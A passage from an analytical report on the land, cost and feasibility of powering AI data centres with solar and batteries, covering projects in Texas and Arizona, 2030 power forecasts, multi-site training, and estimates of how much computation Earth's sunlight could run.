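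In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data centre that worked this way, although Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes a small off-grid solar and battery system that the cloud company Crusoe had developed with two partners.

Hydrogen could replace gas as the backup. A site would make it from surplus electricity in summer and use it in winter, when there is less sunlight. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) identifies this seasonal variation as a difficulty for solar-powered AI sites.

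### Putting a price on delay

Newkirk and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, simulating 4,317 locations across the continental United States. For each, they designed four power supplies for the same 100,000 GPUs: two kinds of solar farm with batteries, a gas plant with diesel backup, and a grid connection. The off-grid systems had to provide full power in at least 99% of hours. The solar designs had no generators, so the study does not cover the mixture of solar and gas that Baranko and colleagues recommend.

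Solar is rarely the cheapest option. The grid generally is, and gas costs less than solar for large sites in most places. In West Texas, power from the cheaper of the two solar designs costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, about two and a half times the white paper's figure for 90% solar. The difference comes partly from doing without gas and partly from different assumptions about equipment prices.

Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits for power:

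Speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Future costs and electricity are both discounted at 7% a year. The cost of lost computing is the number of idle GPU-hours times $2.40, the hourly rental price of an H100. A solar plant takes two years to build. A gas plant takes about four, because the turbine takes three years to arrive and 30% of the construction has to wait for it. A grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region.

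With cooling, each GPU draws about a kilowatt, so losing an hour of its computing costs roughly nine times as much as powering it for an hour with West Texas solar. By the study's formula, starting a year later than the solar site adds about $0.25 to the cost of every kilowatt-hour over the life of the project, and starting two years later adds about $0.50. Few differences in electricity price are that large. When the cost of delay is included, solar is the cheapest choice in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If a gas plant takes only three years, solar is cheapest in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

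The result depends heavily on valuing a GPU-hour at its rental price of $2.40. That price covers the cost of the chip as well as a profit, so it overstates the loss for a company that can postpone buying its chips until the power is ready. Newkirk and colleagues argue that the price is, if anything, too low for a leading developer, whose training runs are worth more than rent. They also calculate the value of a GPU-hour at which solar and the grid would tie, which has a median of $1.61 across locations. If delay costs less than that per GPU-hour, or about two thirds of the rental price, the grid beats solar in about half the country.

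Gas power gets cheaper as plants get bigger, while the cost of solar power barely changes, so gas would probably do better at a gigawatt site than at the 131-megawatt one in the study. The study also assumes that developers can acquire land without delay, which favours solar because it needs thousands of acres. But the grid price excludes new substations and power lines, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

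### Idle chips or extra panels

A data centre could also do less work when sunlight is scarce. EPRI (2016), the American electricity industry's research institute, lists managing the load and adding local generators as the two ways to ease the trade-off between cost and reliability in an off-grid system. This trade-off is unusual for AI because the chips cost far more than the power supply. Vernon estimates that a complete data centre, including servers, costs about $40,000 per kilowatt.

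At that price, shutting the chips down every night makes no financial sense. A site that ran only on direct sunlight would need three or four times as many chips to do the same work, which would add about $80,000 to $120,000 per kilowatt. Vernon's solar and battery system at Yuma costs about $11,600 per kilowatt before tax credits, excluding the generators.

The answer reverses for the few darkest days. The table compares ways of getting through them at Yuma, per kilowatt of load.

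| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Enough extra panels for the darkest day | $7,500 |
| Spare chips to make up 5% lost computing | $2,000 |
| Diesel generators | $800, plus fuel |
| Spare chips to make up 1% lost computing | $400 |

Vernon concludes that spare chips are better value than generators, because 1% more computing capacity costs half as much as the generators. If more than 2% of computing is lost, the generators are cheaper to install. The 1% figure is probably too low, so the choice is closer than Vernon suggests. Either option costs much less than the extra panels.

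Newkirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the rental price. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% recovers computing worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour of electricity. That is more than the extra panels and batteries cost in every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about $0.02, and they found no location where a higher target would pay for itself. A company that relied only on panels and batteries would therefore do best to accept a few dozen lost hours a year.

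A site that answers users' requests could send some of that work to another region, as Vernon suggests, while a training site would have to slow down. Training is harder to move because its chips exchange data constantly, and long distances slow that exchange. The battery gives operators hours of warning, enough time to pause low-priority jobs or transfer them. Moving work requires unused chips at the other site, and it saves money only if those chips would have been idle anyway.

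### Direct-current sites

Solar panels produce direct current, batteries store it and chips run on it, but most data centres distribute alternating current. Vernon notes that the least efficient ones convert between the two five or six times, losing energy at each step. The engineering company ABB built several direct-current data centres around 2011, but the idea faded because operators could get most of the benefit by changing only the wiring inside the racks. A site with its own panels and batteries would benefit more from direct-current distribution, since its power starts out as direct current.

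Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a direct-current design costs 18% less per kilowatt-hour on average. In West Texas the cost falls from $0.33 to $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, saving $570 million over the life of a 100,000-GPU site. About half of the average saving comes from lower energy losses and half from leaving out inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Only the lower losses reduce the number of panels needed, probably by less than a tenth.

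The outdoor batteries can also replace the short-term backup batteries that data centres keep indoors, which Vernon values at about $750 per kilowatt. Vernon's design splits a 100-megawatt site into ten blocks, each with its own panels and batteries, so that a fault in one block does not stop the others.

Safety is the main technical obstacle. When a switch opens, current can jump the gap as an arc. Alternating current reverses direction 100 or more times a second, which helps the arc die out, but direct current sustains it, so direct-current switches must be much larger. Industry standards are also unsettled, and some protective equipment is not yet on sale. Nobody has tested a complete system at 100 megawatts, so the first sites may achieve only part of the 18%.

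### Where the models agree and what they omit

The land estimates agree more closely than the cost estimates. One of the sample designs by Newkirk and colleagues, in southern California, has 447 megawatts of panels for 50,000 GPUs, which would draw about 50 megawatts on average with cooling. The table compares this design with the others. The land areas assume the density of tracking solar farms, except for the white paper's design, which uses the area Reinhardt gives.

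| Design | Panels per MW of load | Land per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon, with generators | 5.3–8.5 MW | 89–144 km² |
| White paper, 90% solar | about 6 MW | 102 km² |
| Newkirk and colleagues, southern California, no generators | about 9 MW | 150 km² |
| Handmer, no generators | 10 MW | 169 km² |
| Vernon, no generators | 15–42 MW | 249–711 km² |

A site in the American Southwest needs one to two times the 83 square kilometres estimated from the yearly average, except under the last row's assumption that the battery carries no energy over from one day to the next. The range would be higher in cloudier regions.

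The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Newkirk and colleagues built their software partly on the white paper's calculator. Their array may also be too small. They deduct 14% for dirt, wiring and similar losses, but then rescale the output so that the best hour of the year counts as 100% of the panels' rating. If the code does what the paper describes, the rescaling cancels the deduction, and a real site would need over a tenth more panels.

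Using typical-year weather adds a smaller error. When Newkirk and colleagues redesigned 28 sites for each year from 2010 to 2023, the average cost was a median of 4.5% higher than for the typical year. The difference was much larger in years with an exceptionally long cloudy spell, and a site that runs for 25 years will probably have at least one such year.

Hourly steps are also too long to show rapid changes in demand. During training, thousands of servers can raise or lower their power draw together within milliseconds, and the batteries and converters have to respond just as fast. Passing all the chips' power through extra equipment to smooth these swings would add about 6% to the cost.

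None of the models includes a cost for the risk that the whole system fails to work as planned. S&P Global (2026) notes that a company with its own power plant takes on the construction, operating and reliability risks that a utility would otherwise carry. Gas-powered sites raise the same concern. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about reliability as developers plan 59 data centres that would generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts.

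## Current projects and forecasts to 2030

Most developers of the largest new AI campuses choose gas or a grid connection, and those that build solar farms usually combine them with one or both. Few plan to run a campus on solar panels and batteries alone, even in the sunniest parts of the United States.

### Google's sites in Texas

Google and Intersect, an energy developer that Google bought in March 2026, are building a data centre next to its own power supply near Pampa, in the Texas Panhandle. According to Intersect (2026), the site, called the Meitner Energy Center, will have more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and battery capacity, and on-site gas will supply a minority of the electricity. Google has not disclosed how much power the data centre will draw (Power Magazine, 2026). Earlier filings put the load at 840 megawatts and describe a connection for selling surplus power to the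 Texas grid, according to New Project Media's *Intersect Power pursuing 840 MW data center conversion*.

The capacities below come from Cleanview's *Meitner Solar* and *Meitner Wind* and from Global Energy Monitor's *Meitner Energy Center*. The average outputs assume capacity factors of 28% for solar and 40% for wind.

| Source | Capacity | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 703 MW | about 200 MW |
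| Wind | 709 MW | about 280 MW |
| Gas engines | 278 MW | as needed |
| Backup gas engines | 49 MW | emergencies only |

Wind and solar would average about 480 megawatts, or 57% of an 840-megawatt load, which is consistent with Google's statement that most of the power will be clean. On a windless night, though, the gas engines could supply at most 328 megawatts. Batteries could cover the shortfall for a while, but in a longer calm, a data centre running at the full 840 megawatts would have to import power or shut down most of its chips.

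At the median density of American solar farms whose panels track the sun, Meitner's solar panels would take up about 16 square kilometres. Supplying the whole load from solar, averaged over a year, would take 70 square kilometres. Wind supplies much of the remaining power, and farmers can keep using most of the land between the turbines.

Google's other joint site with Intersect, in Haskell County, Texas, has a solar and battery plant called Quantum. Intersect lists it at 840 megawatts of panels and 1.3 gigawatt-hours of storage, but also gives its solar capacity as 640 megawatts, which is probably the AC rating. The plant was due to start up in June 2026, when construction of the data centre had only recently begun.

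Quantum would average about 180 megawatts from roughly 14 square kilometres, close to the 12 watts per square metre used in the simple arithmetic. But its 1.3-gigawatt-hour battery could supply that much power for only seven hours, about half a winter night. If the battery had to last 18 hours, as in Vernon's off-grid design, it could support a load of 72 megawatts. A data centre that needs constant power would therefore still rely on another source.

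A solar project that Google is backing in Arkansas will have even less storage for its size. It will have 2.5 gigawatts of generation and 2.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries (Johnson, 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*), enough to store a little over an hour of full output. The project is due in 2029 and will feed the regional grid.

### SpaceX's plan for Arizona

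SpaceX wants to build a data centre called Colossus 3 near Willcox, in Cochise County, Arizona. It could draw up to 6 gigawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). De Leon's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026) reports that county planners have recommended approval with 13 conditions and that the planning commission is due to vote on 9 December 2026.

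The application covers 747 acres (3 square kilometres), and SpaceX owns or is buying about 1,351 acres in all. Six gigawatts spread over 747 acres is about 2,000 watts per square metre, twice the power of full sunlight. Spread over all 1,351 acres, it is about 1,100 watts per square metre, still more than full sunlight, so even perfectly efficient panels covering the whole property could not run the site at noon.

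| Way of supplying 6 GW | Land | Share of Cochise County |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, yearly average only | 500 km² | 3% |
| Off-grid solar with generators | 590 km² | 4% |
| Off-grid solar without generators | 1,500 km² | 9% |

The off-grid rows use Vernon's simulations for Tucson, the nearest city he modelled. The county is sunny and sparsely populated, so it probably has enough land for the first two options. SpaceX instead intends to buy power from two local cooperatives, and has offered to pay about $3.6 billion for power lines and substations. The radio station KJZZ reported that gas turbines would power the site until the cooperatives could generate enough electricity, but Voltgrid News found no confirmation from SpaceX.

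The supply for the requested 6 gigawatts does not exist yet. SpaceX would build in four stages, and under the proposed conditions it could not connect any stage until the cooperatives confirmed that they had the power for it.

The budget also looks small for 6 gigawatts of working chips. *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) puts the project at $50 billion. At the prices in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the buildings for 6 gigawatts would cost about $54 billion and the chips at least another $90 billion. The $50 billion may therefore cover only the buildings, or only the first stages.

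### Why developers choose gas and the grid

Developers make similar choices elsewhere in the sunny Southwest. Meta's latest solar purchase in Texas has less than half the capacity of the gas plant planned for its El Paso data centre, according to *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas* (Nutall, 2026). A solar farm's average output is at most a third of its capacity, so the purchase would supply less than a sixth of the electricity the gas plant could generate if it ran continuously.

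At Goodnight, another Google campus in the Panhandle, the computing equipment will need about 1 gigawatt. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) describes 525 megawatts of approved grid load, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm under separate ownership, and a proposed 933-megawatt gas plant. The campus stands on former ranch land, so a lack of open land is unlikely to explain the choice of gas.

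Gas appeals to developers mainly because it runs at night. A solar site needs batteries and usually generators, so a developer who chooses solar may still have to order gas equipment and secure a pipeline. A developer who uses only gas has one system to design and can fit the plant on the campus.

Gas also lets a developer start before the grid connection is ready. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. In the United States, Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Many American developers are turning to on-site gas because grid upgrades are late, according to Modern Power Systems, often with batteries to absorb sharp swings in the chips' power demand.

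The queue also delays solar farms whose owners want to sell surplus power. Infrasure's *Meitner Solar (ERCOT-25INR0080)* shows that Meitner's solar farm applied for a grid connection in August 2022, signed an agreement in January 2024 and is expected to start operating in December 2027. That is more than five years, even though Infrasure calls Texas's connection process the fastest among the major American grids. Building without a grid connection would save time, but the owner would then have to waste the surplus.

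Some of these delays may shrink. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the queued projects in the near term. In the United States, six regional grid operators have sent the federal regulator proposals for new rules on large loads, according to Power Magazine.

Buyers of gas turbines also face a queue. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. In simulations by Newkirk and colleagues, off-grid solar was usually the cheapest choice once the cost of waiting for power was included. Developers still order turbines, perhaps because of delays in assembling land for solar and the risk that an untested system fails, neither of which the model includes.

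Local opposition could make the land harder to assemble. Cochise County received more than 1,000 public comments on Colossus 3, and its staff called the response "overwhelmingly opposed". Letters against the project fill 2,672 pages, compared with 216 pages in favour. Residents worry about water, noise and dust, and Arizona's attorney general has asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews. A solar farm for the same load would avoid some of these objections, but it would cover roughly a hundred times as much land and have many more neighbours.

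Lenders and utilities must also consider the risk that the data centre closes. Epoch AI notes that utilities hesitate to build for very large AI customers because demand could fall or a young company could go bankrupt. A remote solar farm with no grid connection carries the same risk because it would have no other buyer for its power, and it is harder to resell than a turbine.

### Forecasts for 2030

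The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and roughly twice what they used in 2025. Their average power use would rise from 55 gigawatts to 108. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) cites a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 TWh from the IEA's later *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

The central forecast implies growth of 14% a year, slower than the 17% rise from 2024 to 2025. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the slower growth to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. The forecast is therefore partly a judgement about how fast suppliers can deliver, and demand for AI could be higher than it suggests. If electricity use kept growing at 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

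In 2024 Epoch AI asked a narrower question, whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, a run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024. Epoch AI estimated the power for such a run in three steps:

- Llama's 16,000 H100 chips, at 1,700 watts each with all overheads, needed 27 megawatts.
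- By 2030, better chips would cut the power needed fourfold, 8-bit numbers would halve it, and longer runs would cut it to a third, for a combined saving of 24 times.
- Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

With the better chips and shorter number formats, the run would get about 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, nearly twice the round figure for a Blackwell data centre. At the Blackwell efficiency, it would need about 11 gigawatts.

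Epoch AI also estimated the power supply. It started with 40 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, to 90 gigawatts in 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run could use about 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainties, the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

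The International AI Safety Report 2026 forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will use 4 to 16 gigawatts. The table converts these forecasts into solar-farm area, assuming 12 watts per square metre of land, and compares the results with the area of Arizona, about 295,000 square kilometres.

| Forecast for 2030 | Power | Solar-farm land | Share of Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres worldwide (IEA) | 108 GW | 9,000 km² | 3.1% |
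| Largest training run, on trend (Epoch AI) | 6 GW | 500 km² | 0.17% |
| Largest single campus (Epoch AI) | 1–5 GW | 83–420 km² | 0.03–0.14% |
| Largest run across several sites (Epoch AI) | 2–45 GW | 170–3,750 km² | 0.06–1.3% |
| Largest training runs (International AI Safety Report) | 4–16 GW | 330–1,330 km² | 0.11–0.45% |

Most off-grid designs for the Southwest need up to twice as much land. Even with twice the land, every data centre in the world would fit in about 6% of Arizona.

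### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Campuses have grown faster than Epoch AI expected. It thought sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, and the New Carlisle campus passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 gigawatts in late 2028.

The evidence is mixed on whether training runs are still growing fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from Llama, a run in mid-2025 would have used about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, used about three times as much. The same trend gives 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP for mid-2026, but Sharma's estimate for frontier runs in 2026 is about half that. Developers may be using more of their new capacity for experiments and for serving users. If so, demand for power could keep rising even if the largest runs stopped growing.

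Epoch AI also doubted that any American power station planned in 2024 could supply an on-site data centre of more than 3 gigawatts by 2030. Developers have since proposed several campuses of that size or larger, including Colossus 3, but none is running yet, so the doubt remains.

### Splitting a training run between sites

A company that cannot get 10 gigawatts at one site might get it by spreading a training run across 23 sites. Epoch AI worked out how to do this with gas plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A data centre beside each plant would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of training data. The sites would then combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch.

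The scheme works only if the sites spend little time waiting for each other. In the example, a model with 72 trillion weights trains on 2 × 10^15 tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million updates. A 100-day run allows 4.8 seconds per update. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre between the sites, and exchanging the results for each update takes about 220 milliseconds in all. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

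The fibre would have to carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of one large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

The run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. That is close to the sustained efficiency calculated earlier for 16-bit work on Blackwell chips, so the example does not rely on optimistic assumptions about hardware.

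Finding the power is harder than connecting the sites. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. Running it around the clock would burn about 50 times as much gas, which its pipeline contract and air permit may not allow. Epoch AI accepts that these plants are unlikely to make so much of their capacity available. It also cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues that found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the American grid for data centres that can cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That is more than the 53 gigawatts by which the IEA expects data centres' average use to rise worldwide by 2030.

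Splitting a training run across sites would also make solar power easier to arrange. In the less sunny eastern states, 10 gigawatts would take around 1,000 square kilometres of solar farm, but each of the 23 sites would need only about 40 to 47 square kilometres. A site under cloud could in principle process a smaller share of each batch, although the run would slow down unless other sites had spare chips.

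Companies still prefer single campuses. A network of distant sites adds points of failure and needs permits in many states, and future training methods may require more communication than long-distance links can handle. Epoch AI expects developers to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place, and concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI's growth significantly. In 2024 it had ranked power as the constraint most likely to limit that growth first. Both views can be right if a shortage of power mainly changes where companies build.

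### Which shortage comes first

Epoch AI's 2024 ranking rests on the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between successive steps of the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

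The ranges for power and chips overlap so much that either could be the tighter limit. The best guess for power, 8 gigawatts, would allow a training run of about 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP, and the best guess for chips would allow 9 × 10^29. This threefold gap is small because each estimate could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

Developers' behaviour is better evidence that power is scarce. They are paying for their own gas plants and grid upgrades, which they would have little reason to do if utilities could connect them promptly. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) also identifies power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. The article covers an IEA report that counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts.

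Chip supply could limit growth more than power does, because a chip shortage would hold back the whole industry, including companies with spare power. In 2024, Epoch AI found that a lack of factory capacity for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, was already limiting production. The IEA still listed both as bottlenecks in 2026. A developer can get around a slow utility by building elsewhere or generating its own power from gas, but very few companies make the most advanced memory.

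Money could run out before either. The IEA reports that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production, and warns that data-centre growth is sensitive to investors' expectations. At Vernon's price of $40,000 per kilowatt, adding 53 gigawatts would cost $2.1 trillion. The actual cost would be higher, because sites need more capacity than they use on average and old chips need replacing. Morales puts spending to 2030 at $4 trillion.

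Power is a significant part of that cost even when electricity is cheap. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run's chips would cost around 40% as much as the chips. If investors lost confidence, orders for turbines and memory would both fall, and the two shortages would ease even without an increase in supply.

A denied permit can stop a single campus, as the dispute in Cochise County shows, but the developer can usually apply elsewhere. Denials would limit the whole industry only if many regions refused at once. For the next few years, power will probably determine when the largest campuses open, while chip production will have more influence on how much computing the industry gets in total.

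### What projects and trends leave out

Announcements are a poor guide to what developers will finish. American developers' plans for data centres with their own generation total about 90 gigawatts, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be supplying data centres worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business. Plans also change. In 2023 Meitner was planned as a hydrogen project with 340 megawatts of solar and 460 megawatts of wind, and both figures have since grown by at least half.

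Case reports are also biased towards gas and the grid, because developers started the projects they cover when solar panels and batteries cost more and nobody had run a large off-grid site. Lenders could become more willing to finance solar campuses in the 2030s if a few succeed, but a few failures could lead them to reject the idea for years.

Epoch AI based its estimate of feasible growth partly on what utilities and analysts expected, and noted that this made the estimate arguably conservative. Utilities plan for the customers they expect, so their plans don't show how much they could build if customers offered to pay more.

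Extrapolating past growth can overestimate future power demand. If the largest site kept doubling every ten months, by the end of 2035 a single campus could draw about 2,000 gigawatts, or 60% of the world's average electricity use in 2025. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but the past data cannot show whether power, chips or money will be the cause.

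## How much computation all of Earth's sunlight could run

Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, more than 50,000 times the electricity the world uses. Most of it could never power computers, because the atmosphere reflects or absorbs a large share, much of the rest falls on oceans, forests and ice, and solar panels turn only part of what remains into electricity.

### From the whole planet to usable electricity

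Air and clouds stop about 45% of the incoming light, according to *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014), so about 95,000 TW reaches the surface. That figure includes the light that land and sea now reflect, because panels would catch it first.

The same source's estimate that only 20% of this light falls on land is too low, as it works out at less than 130 watts per square metre. The average over land is 184 watts, almost the same as over the oceans, according to readings from 760 ground stations combined with climate models. At that average, the world's 149 million square kilometres of land receive 27,400 TW.

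Much of that land is unsuitable for solar panels, so Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* halves the area to leave out forests and ice. The remaining half includes most deserts and probably gets more than half of the light, so halving the light is slightly pessimistic. The last three steps in the table use the same panels and row spacing as the earlier examples.

| Step | Power left |
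|---|---|
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 173,000 TW |
| Air and clouds reflect 26% | 128,000 TW |
| Air and clouds absorb 19% of the original | 95,000 TW |
| Leave out the oceans | 27,400 TW |
| Leave out forests and ice (half the land) | 13,700 TW |
| Panels convert 25% | 3,400 TW |
| Heat, dust and wiring take a fifth | 2,700 TW |
| Panels cover only 30% of the ground | 820 TW |

The resulting 820 TW is 0.5% of the original sunlight, but about 40 times the roughly 20 TW that people now use from all sources. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would power 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP/s, enough to finish the 10^27 FLOP training run discussed earlier in just over a second.

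The last step depends on how the panels are arranged. Laying them flat, edge to edge, would raise the total to 2,700 TW but would leave no room for roads or anything else.

### Why the published ceilings differ

Tom Murphy, who writes the blog Do the Math, calculated in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) that solar plants covering all of Earth's land would produce about 7,000 TW. He multiplied the incoming sunlight by 70% for the share that Earth absorbs, 28% for land's share of the surface and 20% for the plants' efficiency. The 70% includes light that the air absorbs before it reaches the ground. Excluding that light lowers the total to about 5,500 TW.

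A 2026 series of essays on how fast an economy run by AI could grow gives 6,000 TW for panels on all land. This figure appears to assume that every square metre of land yields 40 watts, as a square metre of panel does at a sunny site. With the average sunlight on land instead, this total also falls to 5,500 TW. The error is small because the sunny tropics make up for much of the dim land near the poles. The assumption that panels cover all land without gaps, including Antarctica, matters more.

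*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) estimates whether astronomers could spot solar panels on a distant planet. It uses the output of real solar farms, 5.4 watts per square metre, from a 2018 study. At that density, farms on all of Earth's land would supply 804 TW. Bolinger and Bolinger measured about twice that density on newer American farms. At their density, the total would be 1,600 to 1,900 TW, if other land yielded as much as American sites do.

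In 2020 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, estimated that covering most of the Earth, including the oceans, with panels as good as the best laboratory cells would supply more than a thousand times the energy civilisation uses, or over 20,000 TW at today's consumption. Cells with six light-absorbing layers had reached 39% efficiency in ordinary sunlight. At that efficiency, generating 20,000 TW would take a little over half of the planet's surface, before losses from heat and dust. Shulman used a cautious figure for sunlight, dividing the amount Earth intercepts by four to allow for clouds, air and the angle of the Sun, although more than half of it reaches the surface.

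Floating panels cost more than panels on land, by at least 10–15% on inland water according to an estimate Shulman cites, and by more on the open sea. He expected cheaper panels to make up for the extra cost. If the cost of panels fell by 20% with each doubling of total production, a 5,000-fold increase in production would make them about 15 times cheaper.

Forethought assumes that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. A 3,000-fold increase in all energy use would bring it to 60,000 TW, or 63% of the sunlight that reaches the surface. Panels would have to cover the whole planet and have close to 68% efficiency, the limit for cells with unlimited layers. The same increase in electricity use alone would bring it to about 10,000 TW. This is much more plausible, but it would still require either putting panels on the oceans or using cells far more efficient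 than those on sale.

Forethought then assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. Multiplying 3,000 by 100 would allow 300,000 times as much AI hardware at constant power per chip, which Forethought rounds to five orders of magnitude. If the 3,000-fold growth is applied to current electricity use, AI would get 1,000 to 3,000 TW. Part of the rise in AI's share has already happened, because AI was using tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, roughly 1% of the world's electricity.

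Sharma uses 10^16 watts (10,000 TW), a round number from the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by their power use. Sharma describes this tier as the energy that strikes a planet from its star, but the sunlight striking Earth is 17 times as much. Generating 10,000 TW of electricity would take good commercial panels covering about half of the planet, with no gaps. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, that much power would run 10^28 FLOP/s. Sharma's more realistic cases give computing 1% to 10% of the power, because a civilisation also has to grow food and run factories. This lowers the result to between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP/s.

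| Estimate | Power | Area and assumptions | FLOP/s at 10^12 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, relative to all energy | 60,000 TW | Whole planet, near-ideal cells | 6 × 10^28 |
| Shulman | over 20,000 TW | Most of the planet, laboratory cells | over 2 × 10^28 |
| Forethought, relative to electricity | 10,000 TW | All land with very good cells, or some ocean | 10^28 |
| Sharma's planetary tier | 10,000 TW | Round number | 10^28 |
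| Murphy | 7,000 TW | All land, no gaps | 7 × 10^27 |
| 2026 series on AI-run growth | 6,000 TW | All land, no gaps | 6 × 10^27 |
| Step-by-step calculation above | 820 TW | Half the land, with gaps | 8.2 × 10^26 |
| Kopparapu and colleagues | 804 TW | All land, older solar farms | 8 × 10^26 |

The estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions about whether to include the oceans, how efficient the solar cells are, and whether to leave gaps between them. Disagreement about the amount of sunlight accounts for very little of the difference.

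### Handmer's planet of GPUs

Handmer's planet-wide figure assumes that every watt of sunlight Earth intercepts reaches a GPU. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) also defines its "Solar Ceiling" as perfect capture of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Dividing 173,000 TW by the 700 watts an H100 draws gives 247 trillion chips. At 60 trillion operations a second each, they would perform 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP/s. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a chip speed that is much too low for AI and a power supply that is much too high.

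Sixty trillion operations a second is close to the H100's speed on the 64-bit numbers that scientific programs use. On 8-bit numbers, the same chip is rated at about 2,000 trillion, 33 times as fast. The table first corrects for this, then reduces the power to the 820 TW calculated above. The last row allows for cooling and other equipment and assumes the chips run at half their rated speed.

| Assumptions | H100 chips | FLOP/s |
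|---|---|---|
| Handmer's original | 247 trillion | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| 8-bit speed | 247 trillion | 4.9 × 10^29 |
| 8-bit speed, realistic solar losses | 1.2 trillion | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| The same, with site overheads and half speed | 0.8 trillion | 7.7 × 10^26 |

The corrected figure is about a twentieth of the original. Handmer understated the chip's speed 33-fold and overstated the power about 210-fold, so the two errors partly cancel.

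Handmer also equated a human brain with 10^17 FLOP/s, so his figure for the whole planet matched about 150 billion people. At that rate, the corrected figure matches 7.7 billion people, slightly fewer than are alive today. Sharma reports estimates for the brain from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the number of people could be up to a hundred times higher. Sharma treats such comparisons only as a yardstick, because equal numbers of operations don't imply equal abilities.

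### Repeating evolution

Ajeya Cotra based an upper estimate of the computation that developing human-level AI might take on evolution, because developers who found no shortcut might have to repeat the search that produced the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each one's nervous system computed about as much as a nematode worm's, or 10^4 FLOP/s. Over roughly a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

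The true requirement is probably many orders of magnitude lower. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives an estimate based on thermodynamics that lowers the upper bound to 2 × 10^40 FLOP. However, Cotra's count covers only the animals' brains, and simulating their surroundings would add to it.

The table shows how long 10^41 FLOP would take with two of the power supplies above, at the efficiencies calculated earlier for present hardware and for the physical limits.

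| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Time at 6,000 TW | Time at 820 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
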